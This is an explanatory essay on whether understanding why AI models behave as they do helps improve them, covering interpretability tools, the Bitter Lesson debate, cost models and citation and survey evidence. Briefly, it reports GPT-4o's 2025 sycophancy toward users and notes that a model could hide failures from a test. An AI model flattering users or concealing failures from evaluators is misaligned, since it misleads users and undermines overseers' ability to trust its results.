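# Does understanding why a model behaves as it does help improve it?

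## The claim, its terms and what counts as help

Developers improve an artificial intelligence (AI) model in three main ways. They can find out why it fails and fix the cause. They can try many changes and keep those that score better, without knowing why they work (unguided search). Or they can keep the same method and increase its scale, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), more training data or more computation. Researchers disagree about how much knowing the cause of a failure adds to search and scale. Looking for the cause also takes skilled people a long time and often ends without an answer.

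The question arises because developers do not write modern AI models by hand. They design a training process that sets a model's parameters, so when the model fails, they have no faulty line of code to look up. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms a model has learned, and in almost all cases do not.

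Analysis is any study meant to explain why a model behaves as it does, whether it uses the model's outputs, training data or internals. Interpretability is the part of analysis that explains a model's behavior by its internal representations and computations.

### A classifier that misses cows

Suppose a classifier names the animal in a photograph, and it is right on 95% of 10,000 test photographs but on only half of the 100 that show a cow on sand. Those 50 mistakes are a tenth of its 500 errors, but fixing them all would raise its overall score to just 95.5%. A developer who watches only the overall score would hardly notice the fault or its repair.

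One team sets out to explain the failure. It finds that the classifier misses pasture cows pasted onto sand but recognises beach cows pasted onto grass. It then goes through the training photographs and finds grass behind nearly every cow. The team's diagnosis (a specific claim about the cause of a specific failure) is that the classifier relies on grass. Its intervention (a deliberate change to alter behaviour) is to rebalance the data with cows on sand, snow, roads and concrete. The team has not looked inside the model, so this is analysis without interpretability.

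A rival team skips the explanation. It trains fifty variants with different learning rates, image crops and layer sizes, and keeps whichever does best on beach cows. That variant may well be better than the original, but it may also just have been lucky. If the original classifier's true success rate is 50%, its score on 100 photographs has a standard error of five points. So if all fifty variants were no better than the original, and their luck was independent, the best would still score around 61%. The team therefore needs a held-out test, one that nobody used while developing the fix.

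The company could instead train a much larger model on ten times as many photographs. The larger collection would include more cows on beaches, so the failure may disappear without anyone learning its cause. But the failure may also persist, because if the same proportion of cows are pictured on grass, grass remains as good a clue as before.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, van Horn and Perona (2018) showed that a commercial recognition service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for cows on a beach included water and seashore and not cow. To measure the effect, they trained a classifier on photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it at those sites and nine new ones. It named the wrong animal in 19% of pictures from the familiar sites and 41% from the new ones.

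When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to the animal, removing most of the background, the error rate fell to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones. The rate at new sites was still more than twice the rate at familiar ones. The cropped pictures still contained some background and still differed in lighting and camera. Reliance on the background probably explains part of the gap between sites, but the cropping test showed that it might not explain all of it.

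### What there is to analyse in a language model

Interpretability researchers now mostly study language models, which developers build in stages. In pretraining, a network processes vast amounts of text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), while an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its errors. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour with examples, preferences or rewards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from model size alone. So developers who improve models without trying to explain their behaviour now do more than train bigger ones.

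Nearly all these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the list for "it" can pick up something about the noun "it" refers to. A feed-forward block, or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the running list and do not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as

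$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the list once attention has added its share. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can examine or alter one of them at a time. These lists are the model's internal activity, and three of the four tools below work on them.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's internal activity. For the cow classifier, they might train a probe to tell from a middle layer whether the photograph contains grass. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that layer, but the cow classifier may not use it in any later layer. A powerful enough probe can also succeed by fitting noise, so careful researchers train it on random labels as well and report the difference between the two results.

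Single units inside a network tend to respond to several unrelated things, so they are hard to use in an explanation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs the first network's internal activity from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at once. Researchers name each feature, such as "meadows", by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The reconstruction loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced part of GPT-4's internal activity with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining computation.

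Steering changes the activity $h$ directly. Researchers average $h$ over inputs with grass and subtract its average over inputs without grass to get a direction $v$. They then replace $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and a negative $\alpha$ pushes away from grass. If pushing away from grass stops the classifier from outputting "cow", that is evidence that the direction affects the output and isn't merely correlated with it. The evidence is limited because the push may also disturb other features, and a direction that works on one set of inputs can fail on another.

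Training data attribution looks for the training examples that led to a model's behaviour. Its best-known form, influence functions, estimates without retraining how a test result would change if one training example counted slightly more. In the cow example, it should find pasture photographs. Barez and colleagues report that the original version performs poorly on neural networks, partly because its derivation assumes that training ended exactly at a minimum of the error, which rarely happens. Later versions drop that assumption.

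*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes evaluations, which elicit behaviour, from interpretability, which probes the causes behind it. The beach-cow test is an evaluation. Finding the cause is a second step, and repairing the model is a third. Barez and colleagues stress that even a mechanism confirmed by experiment does not guarantee control over the behaviour, since other parts of the network may compensate when someone alters the mechanism.

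### Four claims under one slogan

People who hold that understanding a model helps to improve it may mean any of these:

- Analysis is necessary for progress.
- Analysis makes progress faster or cheaper.
- Analysis yields fixes that hold in new situations.
- Analysis shows which fixes to avoid.

Few specialists argue that, in general, improving a model requires understanding it. Sharkey and colleagues, who want more interpretability research, grant that AI capabilities do not require it. Narrower claims are more common. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment (roughly, that its goals match human goals) without interpretability. That claim is about verifying a model, and it could be true even if improving the model did not require interpretability.

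Understanding a model could make it faster to improve. Orgad and colleagues describe current improvements in model design as largely trial and error, and suggest that knowing how a design choice affects behaviour would narrow the range of changes worth trying, saving labour and computation. Testing this would require comparing the total labour and computation used with and without such understanding, including the weeks spent on explanations that led nowhere.

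A fix can work in the situations where it was tested and still fail in new ones. After retraining on photos of cows on beaches, the classifier may have learned only that cows stand on grass or sand, in which case it would pass the beach test and fail in snow. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that success on a stand-in task supports a wider conclusion only if the evidence rules out other internal explanations that would do as well on the stand-in but fail on the real goal. A diagnosis helps here if the team can use it to choose which new situations to test.

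Ruling out fixes is the least visible benefit, because people don't publish experiments they didn't run. Once the team knows about the grass, it can skip buying another 20,000 pasture photographs. Sometimes the fix to rule out is waiting for a bigger model. Orgad and colleagues list fabricated information, biases and vulnerability to adversarial inputs among the failures that persist or worsen with scale. Theirs is a position paper, and whether a given failure belongs on that list needs to be checked for each model.

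Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others, or may even count against them. Suppose the unguided team finds a good fix in two days while the diagnosis takes two weeks. Analysis was then neither necessary nor faster, but the fix based on the diagnosis may still be the only one that works in snow. A correct diagnosis can also rule out a dozen repairs without suggesting one. When developers improve a model without an explanation, they show that progress doesn't always require one, but not whether an explanation would have helped them improve it sooner.

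### What would have happened anyway

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if it yields insights about a model that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives", such as better performance or safety. This definition makes it possible to test whether understanding a model helps improve it. They use "interpretability" broadly enough to include explanations based on training data, so the definition fits analysis in general.

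They grade actionability on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely someone has specified the action. "This could inform data collection" scores low, and "add 2,000 photographs of cows on surfaces other than grass" scores high. Validation is how well someone has tested whether the action helps. An untried recommendation scores low, however exact its wording, and a measured improvement on a held-out test scores high.

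Their definition of an action contains a third requirement, which is the hardest to meet. An action is a decision that people make in response to the insight and that "would not have been taken otherwise". A concrete, thoroughly validated recommendation can still fail this condition. For example, anyone who sees a classifier miss cows on sand will think of adding images of cows on sand to the training data, even without a diagnosis.

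We can test this condition by comparing what happened with the analysis to what would have happened without it. The difference is the analysis's counterfactual contribution. Suppose the company, knowing only the bad score, adds images of cows on beaches and reaches 90% on sand and 60% on snow. With the diagnosis, it adds images of cows on many surfaces and reaches 90% on sand and 88% on snow. The diagnosis then contributed 28 points on snow and nothing on sand. Comparing the repaired classifier only with the broken one, which scored 50% on sand, would wrongly credit the diagnosis with a 40-point gain that the company would have made without it.

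For a good comparison, the "without" side should get the same time and computation and use the best ordinary method available, the baseline. For a language model, that usually means prompting (rewording the instructions) or fine-tuning (a short round of further training). Orgad and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers too often compare their methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". They also want evidence that a fix works in other settings and leaves unrelated abilities intact. Their definition covers human decisions, but the test works equally well when an AI agent picks the next experiment.

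Most evidence on the question falls short of this comparison, some of it far short. Arguments from principle can establish what would have to be true for analysis to help, but not how often it is true. Surveys and citation counts can show whether researchers believe they use analysis and whether they credit it, but not whether their work would have gone differently without it. A case history can show an explanation leading to an improvement, or developers managing without one, but what would have happened otherwise is always a guess. Controlled experiments with a strong baseline can measure the contribution of analysis directly, at least for the models and failures they cover. Laboratories' reports on deployed models can show that analysis affected decisions about real products, but a company that ships one version seldom finds out how the other would have done. The closest evidence comes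 from trials that give several people or AI agents the same failure to work on and show the analysis to only some of them, though the failures chosen may not resemble those that developers face.

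## Arguments from principle for and against

Developers who want to repair a model usually have more possible fixes than they can try. The main argument for diagnosis is that it shortens the list. A team that knows its classifier relies on grass to recognise cows can work on the training photographs instead of adjusting learning rates and layer sizes. Orgad and colleagues point out that even a partial diagnosis can shorten the list, because it rules out some explanations of the failure.

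Knowing the cause of a fault should also help a team foresee the side effects of a fix. The team could stop the classifier relying on grass by training it on animals cut out of their backgrounds. But habitat helps distinguish animals that look alike, such as mountain goats and white farm goats, so the team would expect this fix to cause some errors with such animals and would know to test for them. Orgad and colleagues hope eventually for "surgical" fixes, which change only the components responsible for a fault and avoid the expense and unexpected effects of retraining, but they concede that these are not yet fully practical.

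A diagnosis may also remain useful after the model is replaced. If a fault arises because nearly every cow in the training photographs has grass behind it, a new model trained on the same photographs will probably have the same fault, and the team can correct the data before training starts. A diagnosis that identifies particular units inside the network is less likely to remain useful, because the same function may well end up in different units after another training run.

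A wrong diagnosis leads the team to the wrong fixes, and it takes as much effort as a right one.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a different case for analysis. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had just announced that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to directly solving practical problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, responded with the story of Galileo. In 1609 Galileo improved the new spyglass from threefold to twentyfold magnification, and the Venetian Senate doubled his salary because it saw the military uses. Galileo then turned the spyglass on the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

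The story is a reason to fund some analysis with no repair in mind, but it isn't evidence that diagnosis makes repairs faster, and Bau doesn't claim that it is. Bau thinks the most important research is meant to improve human insight, not to make AI smarter. One success is also little evidence of how often curiosity leads to discoveries, since people who pointed a lens at something and learned nothing tend to be forgotten. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work has value, but think the field would have more impact if researchers kept track of what their findings allow people to do.

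### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument against relying on human insight comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), reviews 70 years of AI research. Chess researchers tried for years to encode how people understand the game, and in 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, when the winning approach combined search with learning through self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

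Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have today's amount, and if that were true, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. Doing so helps at first, but progress then levels off, and methods that can use more computation overtake those built on human knowledge.

If a fix based on analysis is like hand-coded chess knowledge, a larger model will eventually make it obsolete. Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, disputes this comparison in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), which answers common objections to the field. He replies to Sutton that analysis can lead to general methods as well as customised ones. He gives the example of positional encodings, which transformers use to represent word order. Studying a limitation in them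 led to schemes that scaled better.

In principle this reply succeeds, because in his essay Sutton argues against building human discoveries into AI systems and does not discuss diagnosing failures. A team that rebalances its cow photographs builds in one human judgement, that the background shouldn't matter, but leaves the classifier to learn everything else.

Potts does not answer Sutton's point that researchers who spend time on human knowledge have less time for methods that use more computation. If a larger model due in six months won't have a particular fault, a month spent finding the cause may be wasted, however general the resulting fix. Some failures have disappeared in later models, but nobody knows in advance which ones the next model will lose. Sutton also grants that building in knowledge "always helps in the short term", so a company that must release a product next month can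 accept the Bitter Lesson and still want a diagnosis.

### Results before theory

Another objection on Potts's list is that AI is a branch of engineering, and engineers go by concrete results. The moderate form of this objection is only that, while the field is young, gathering evidence messily is more efficient than stopping to work out theories. Potts replies that AI needs scientific theories just as epidemiologists need genetics and structural engineers need models of wind shear, and that deep causal theories "always lead to transformative new hypotheses, techniques, and products".

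"Always" is too strong, and the comparisons with bridges and epidemics both come from fields where the useful theory already exists. They are a good answer to the view that engineers never need theory, but not to the moderate version of it. People built bridges and fought epidemics long before they had those theories, and AI may still be at that stage.

Machine-learning researchers argued about this publicly in December 2017. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht had won an award at NIPS, the field's leading conference, and Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become "alchemy". According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he was complaining that the field increasingly depended on tricks that worked well but that researchers understood very poorly.

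In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, calls Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argues that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics. Theorists, he says, prefer simple phenomena and take up a complex one only once it matters in practice. He adds that demanding theory has already done harm. For more than ten years the field abandoned neural networks, which often worked well, for methods with a mathematical guarantee that training would succeed.

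The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) explain that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, not more theorems. They wanted controlled experiments that explain why something works instead of "trying things until they work", and they were not asking anyone to invent less. LeCun calls understanding a good thing but objects to making it a condition of using a method.

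Their disagreement was mostly about general theory, but a team can diagnose a particular failure without one. LeCun's own example of the steam engine is a case of this. James Watt had no thermodynamics, but he worked out that the existing engine wasted most of its steam reheating a cylinder it had just cooled, so he added a separate condenser to keep the cylinder hot. The addendum describes a smaller case, a training failure that followed a change in how software rounded numbers. The speech had cited the failure as evidence that a standard training method was unstable. A colleague then found that the change had rounded one of the method's settings from 0.999 to 1, which caused divisions by zero. Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was a software bug and not a fault in the method, so the repair was needed in one line of code rather than in the method.

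Working without explanations also requires a reliable score. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that deep learning could put methods before theory because its methods visibly and measurably improved predictions. They think that research on explaining AI lacks any such signal, so more methods there would probably add to the confusion. For the same reason, unguided search is a limited way to repair models. It suits failures that a test measures well, such as missed cows, but if a model hides its failure from the test, searching for better scores may select for better concealment.

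Potts answers the complaint that interpretability has produced few improvements with a list of examples and a broader claim, that all major innovations in AI come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. Potts's definition of interpretability includes informal analysis mixed with intuition and trial and error. A definition this broad makes the claim hard to dispute, but the claim then provides little evidence about whether the field's specialised tools are worth the effort.

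Potts is more doubtful about safety. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI traced the causes by informal analysis and fixed the problem by changing the post-training and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model. Potts concludes that interpretability still has no success story in safety. The case does support analysis in the wider sense, since finding the causes was part of fixing the problem.

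That was in August 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has since moved from trying to understand models completely towards nearer-term safety work, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's reason is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their outputs may reveal less. If so, the informal methods that were enough for GPT-4o could work less well.

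### Can anyone explain so complex a system?

All the arguments so far assume that a diagnosis can be found. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt this for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model through its individual units and the circuits they form. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare AI models to the weather and to living things. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

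They also argue from compression. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to leave out the unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

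This is a strong argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but a much weaker one against diagnosis, which has to explain only one failure. "It relies on grass" is far from a full description of an image classifier, but it is enough for the team to work out which photographs to collect. The point about unusual cases still applies to diagnosis. A team that has found one cause may stop looking and miss a second, such as unfamiliar lighting. Some failures may also result from thousands of small influences, in which case no short diagnosis exists.

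Potts argues, against people who think interpretability is impossible, that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that humans designed, and biologists haven't given up on living things. The strongest part of this argument is that researchers can record everything that happens in a network, alter any part and run it again, which no biologist can do with an animal. Determinism is a weaker reason, because a deterministic system can still be too complicated to summarise. The argument gives good reason to try to understand networks, but it doesn't show that researchers can do so quickly or easily enough to help repair a model.

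Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that attempts to understand models have a dismal track record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model, barely changed in one test when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. DeepMind researchers spent months finding components involved in a single task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and these components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. These results are good reasons to distrust particular tools, but only the last compares a tool with an ordinary alternative, and it concerns detecting a problem rather than fixing one.

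Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, and report that they have used this approach to make models more honest and harder to attack. This also counts as interpretability under Orgad and colleagues' definition. So Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with Potts more about the level at which to study a model's internals than about whether to study them.

### What a diagnosis has to save

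Much of the dispute depends on how much effort a diagnosis takes, how often it is right, and how much effort it takes to find a fix without one. Suppose a team has 20 candidate fixes, of which exactly one works. Each trial takes 1 unit of effort and gives a clear answer. If the team tries the fixes in random order, it is equally likely to succeed on any of the 20 trials, so unguided search takes 10.5 units on average.

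Now suppose that a diagnosis costs 4 units and names 5 of the 20 candidates. If the right fix is among them, the team finds it after 3 trials on average. If not, the team wastes 5 trials and needs another 8 on average to find it among the remaining 15, making 13. When the shortlist contains the right fix with probability $p$, the expected total is

$$4 + 3p + 13(1-p) = 17 - 10p$$

At 80% the total is 9.0 units, a modest saving. At 50% it is 12, so the team would have done better to start trying things immediately. The two approaches break even at 65%.

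The result depends heavily on how many units each trial uses. In the table, the diagnosis always uses 4 units, and only the number of units per trial varies.

| Cost of one trial | Unguided search | Diagnosis first, right 80% of the time | How often the diagnosis must be right to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52.5 | 29.0 | 33% |
| 1 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 5.25 | 6.5 | cannot break even |
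| 0.1 | 1.05 | 4.5 | cannot break even |

Once a trial costs less than about 0.53 units, even a diagnosis that is always right costs more than it saves. Some trials already take very little compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents test fixes in training runs of about 30 minutes on a single chip. Repeating the pretraining of a large model is at the other extreme. The break-even point depends on the ratio of trial cost to diagnosis cost, so it stays the same if AI lowers both at the same rate.

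Running trials in parallel saves time but not computation. A team that tests all 20 fixes at once gets its answer in 1 unit of time but pays for 20 trials. It could instead spend 4 units each of time and money on the diagnosis, test the 5 named fixes together, and test the other 15 only if those fail. If the diagnosis is right 80% of the time, this takes 5.2 units of time on average but only 12 units of money. A university lab would probably still do the diagnosis, but a company in a hurry with spare chips would skip it.

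Other changes to the assumptions favour diagnosis. With 100 candidates and the same shortlist of 5, a diagnosis that is right only half the time saves 22.5 trials on average. Separately, if a diagnosis also applies to a second model that needs a different fix, the team does the work once and uses it twice, so the accuracy it needs to break even falls from 65% to 45%. This gain disappears if the same fix works on both models, because a team that found the fix by unguided search could reuse it too.

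A useless fix can also pass the test by luck. Suppose each useless fix has a 5% chance of passing, and the team stops at the first fix that passes. Unguided search then ends with a useless fix about 36% of the time. With the diagnosis that is right 80% of the time, this falls to about 17%, because the team usually tries fewer useless fixes before it reaches the good one. A held-out test would catch many of these mistakes with or without the diagnosis.

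Experienced developers have hunches about which fix to try, so the calculation favors diagnosis most when it assumes that the team would otherwise choose at random. If a free hunch puts the right fix among the first five half the time, search takes only 8 units, and a diagnosis that replaces the hunch must be right more than 90% of the time to justify the 4 units it takes. Nobody has good general figures for how often diagnoses or hunches are right, so the calculation can't settle the question by itself.

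### The value of an explanation

Decision theory has a general form of this calculation. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman argues that calls for "actionable" interpretability are too vague until researchers specify the decision that an explanation is meant to improve. They need to specify the possible states of the world, the available actions, the information the decision-maker sees and how to score each action in each state. They also need to know how often each state occurs together with each piece of information.

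The value of a piece of information is then the expected payoff of the best decision made with it, minus that of the best decision made without it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, set this out formally. For an action $a$, a state $s$, a payoff $u(a,s)$ and a piece of information $v$, the value is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\,[u(a,s)\mid v]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\,[u(a,s)]$$

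In the repair example, the state is which of the 20 fixes works, the action is the order in which to try them, and the payoff is minus the number of trials. Without a diagnosis, the best order takes 10.5 trials on average. With a diagnosis that is right 80% of the time, it takes 5. The diagnosis therefore saves 5.5 trials, and making it uses the equivalent of 4. If it were right only 25% of the time, it would save none, because five fixes chosen at random would include the working one just as often.

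This definition helps identify tests in which even a good explanation could add little. Hullman gives the example of an auditor who must decide whether a model's developers trained it on toxic comments, and who sees the model's inputs and outputs along with features from a sparse autoencoder. Suppose only one model in ten had such training. An auditor who never flags anything is right 90% of the time, so no explanation could add more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. A small gain might mean that the explanation was poor, or just that there was little room for improvement. Hullman notes that the state could instead be whether a fix based on the features reduces toxicity on a held-out test, which comes closer to testing whether the explanation helps improve the model.

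Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed entirely from a model's input and prediction has no value to an ideal reasoner who already has both, because it adds no information. Such an explanation can still help people, who are not ideal reasoners, to use information they would otherwise miss. A diagnosis that draws on the training data or a new experiment can also add information that the input and prediction lack.

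Only experiments can establish whether explanations help people. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI assistance, about half of which provided explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. But most people making decisions with AI assistance are deciding whether to trust a prediction, which is a different task from repairing the model that made it.

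## What surveys and citation counts show

One way to find out whether analysis helps is to look for its influence on other people's research. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is the largest attempt, combining citation counts, a survey of researchers and a review of influential papers. It responded to a common complaint in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's language models. Critics said analysis rarely told anyone how to improve a model and so had little effect on how people built new ones.

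Mosbach and colleagues include any paper that aims for a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work internally. This covers nearly all analysis of language models, but also some papers that measure a weakness without explaining it.

### Who cites analysis

The citation network starts with 9,248 papers published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences. It also includes the papers that these cited and the papers that cited them, found through the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. In total, it has 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations.

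Average citation counts are misleading, because a few famous papers collect most of the citations. Mosbach and colleagues therefore used the citation success index, which is the probability that a randomly chosen analysis paper has more citations than a randomly chosen paper on another subject from the same year. An index of 50% means that neither subject has an advantage. Against machine translation papers from 2023, the index was 57.1%. Only two subjects, ethics and large language models, had an advantage over analysis that year.

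Among conference papers whose subject the organisers had recorded, analysis papers received 2,283 citations, and 63% of these came from papers on other subjects. That share is roughly typical of NLP subjects. Of the examples given, papers on large language models cited analysis papers most heavily, at 11.2% of their references, compared with 1.3% for papers on detecting sentiment in text.

Another measure, betweenness centrality, scores a paper by how often it lies on the shortest chain of citations between two others. For example, a study of how one model handles several languages might link a paper on translation to a paper on grammar. Analysis papers had the second-highest median score of any subject, behind papers on large language models.

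NLP researchers know about analysis and refer to it often, but a citation doesn't show that they used it to improve anything. They may cite a paper because it gave them an idea, because reviewers expect to see it, or because they disagree with it. Semantic Scholar sorts citations by purpose, and influential analysis papers are cited mostly for background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. Orgad and colleagues take this as evidence that the influence of analysis is mainly conceptual. That seems fair, although the categories are too coarse to show whether the citing researchers changed how they trained or designed a model.

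The network also leaves out work that developers never publish. This includes both fixes found by tracing a fault to the training data and fixes found by trial and error, so the omission could make understanding look either more or less useful than it is. Much research on models' internals also appears in blog posts and online forums, which were not part of the starting set.

### What researchers believe

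Between March and June 2024, Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom did not work on analysis. Almost all respondents (133) said analysis was important. When selecting their reasons, 90% chose understanding what models can and cannot do, but only 50% chose improving models' capabilities.

The survey also asked respondents to rate their agreement with two statements about the previous five years: that progress in NLP would have been impossible without findings from analysis, and that it would have been slower without them. Most thought progress would have been slower but not impossible.

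These are only opinions, and Mosbach and colleagues deliberately left "progress" undefined. A respondent who counts better understanding as progress could agree that analysis speeds up progress without believing that it has improved any model.

Respondents who worked on analysis, read a lot of it or often used its concepts rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. This result deserves some weight because one would expect people to overrate their own field. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these respondents may be better informed. Alternatively, the two groups may have different papers in mind, since outsiders tend to read only the famous ones. In that case both groups could be right, because a few analyses may have helped a great deal while the average one did little.

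Opinions also varied by subject. Seventy-two percent of respondents called analysis "very important" for work on bias, and 63% said the same for work on reasoning and factual accuracy. For engineering large language models, 47% called it somewhat important and 31% not important. The word "engineering" may have affected these answers, because elsewhere in the questionnaire the same heading covers running training across many machines and keeping it stable. Some respondents may have been thinking about hardware and not about why a model gives wrong answers, so the 31% may not reflect a serious objection from the people closest to model building.

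Among respondents outside the field, 60% said analysis had given them research ideas, and 65% said it had changed how they thought about models' abilities and limits. Only nine of all 138 respondents reported no influence on their own work. These answers are more reliable than guesses about the whole of NLP, because people know more about their own work, but a research idea may not lead to a better model.

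The respondents were not a representative sample. They chose to take part, and people who think analysis is useless had little reason to spend about 12 minutes on a survey about it. PhD students made up 41.3% of respondents. Another 27 respondents were researchers in industry, but only one was a practitioner, someone who applies NLP without doing research. The survey also closed before the first reasoning models came out later in 2024, so it provides little evidence about analysis of the models that developers now build.

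### The papers that analysis influenced

Mosbach and colleagues also took the ten most cited analysis papers and found 456 papers on other subjects that Semantic Scholar's software marks as "highly influenced" by at least one of them. Two of the team labelled the themes of each of the 456 from its title and abstract. More than 33% proposed new methods, and Mosbach and colleagues present these papers as counterexamples to the claim that analysis doesn't lead to better models.

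Some of these are good counterexamples. Many new methods for in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt, cite research by Min and colleagues on those examples. Others are less convincing. Many new methods for reducing bias cite datasets that test models for stereotypes, which evaluate bias but don't explain it. Part of the 33% therefore reflects the value of good evaluations, and the themes don't show how large that part is.

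About a third of the 456 papers influenced by analysis proposed a new method, similar to the 32% among the 50 most cited papers on subjects other than analysis. The comparison is rough, because those 50 papers are famous and most of the 456 are not, but it gives no sign that papers influenced by analysis are especially likely to propose methods.

The same 50 papers provide the best evidence on the other side. They include the papers on BART, a widely used language model, and prefix-tuning, an efficient way of adapting a model to a new task. According to Semantic Scholar's labels, 28 of the 50 were not strongly influenced by any analysis paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential work in NLP acknowledges analysis but is probably not driven by it.

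That conclusion fits the 28 papers better than the other 22, each of which was strongly influenced by at least one analysis paper. When the study counted conference papers by subject, only about 7% were on analysis, so a strong influence on 44% of the most cited papers in other subjects is considerable. But the labels don't establish whether any of the 22 would have turned out differently without the analysis. They can also miss influences that researchers absorbed years earlier and didn't cite.

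Mosbach and colleagues asked survey respondents what was missing from analysis, and a quarter of those who answered wanted a more unified picture. The next most common complaints were that analysis lacked practical use, did not improve models and did not lead to action. Some respondents who saw little use for analysis thought that good models need only scale and performance. Others rejected the survey's premise and valued analysis as science, whether or not it improved models.

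Even researchers who try to make interpretability work practical face the complaint that it does not lead to action. Orgad and colleagues report on a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, meaning work that leads people to do something they otherwise would not have done. For 21.8% of the submissions, at least one reviewer objected that the work was not actionable enough. That figure may overstate the problem, since one reviewer's objection was enough for a paper to be counted, or understate it, since a reviewer can find a paper impractical and not mention it, and the researchers who submitted had presumably tried to be practical.

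### People who use explanations at work

Surveys of practitioners mostly cover older and simpler tools than those interpretability researchers now develop. The most common are SHAP and LIME, which alter parts of an input, such as individual words, to estimate how much each part contributed to the output. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier studies, finds that companies have increased their use of interpretability toolkits in recent years. Practitioners also increasingly adapt the explanations to their readers. This is evidence of demand, but much of it comes from people who want to understand or audit a model's decisions, rather than from developers trying to improve the model.

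Interviews support the same conclusion. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed ten industry experts and five academic researchers between December 2023 and September 2024. Most wanted explanations so they could justify a model's outputs to users, clients or regulators. Several also mentioned debugging, but the team listed improving the model as a motive for only one interviewee. Eleven of the 15 found their current explanation methods insufficient for their goals. Most of the interviewees' projects involved classifiers, for tasks such as matching CVs to jobs, and they considered their usual methods impractical for large language models. Their dissatisfaction is therefore poor evidence about probes or sparse autoencoders.

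Moshkovitz and colleagues got more favourable answers from 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Eighteen had wanted to debug or improve a model. Fifteen of the 34 said the methods had helped significantly with their goals, 11 said moderately, and one said not at all. But only six of the 34 worked in industry, and the published answers don't show how many of the 18 ended up with a better model.

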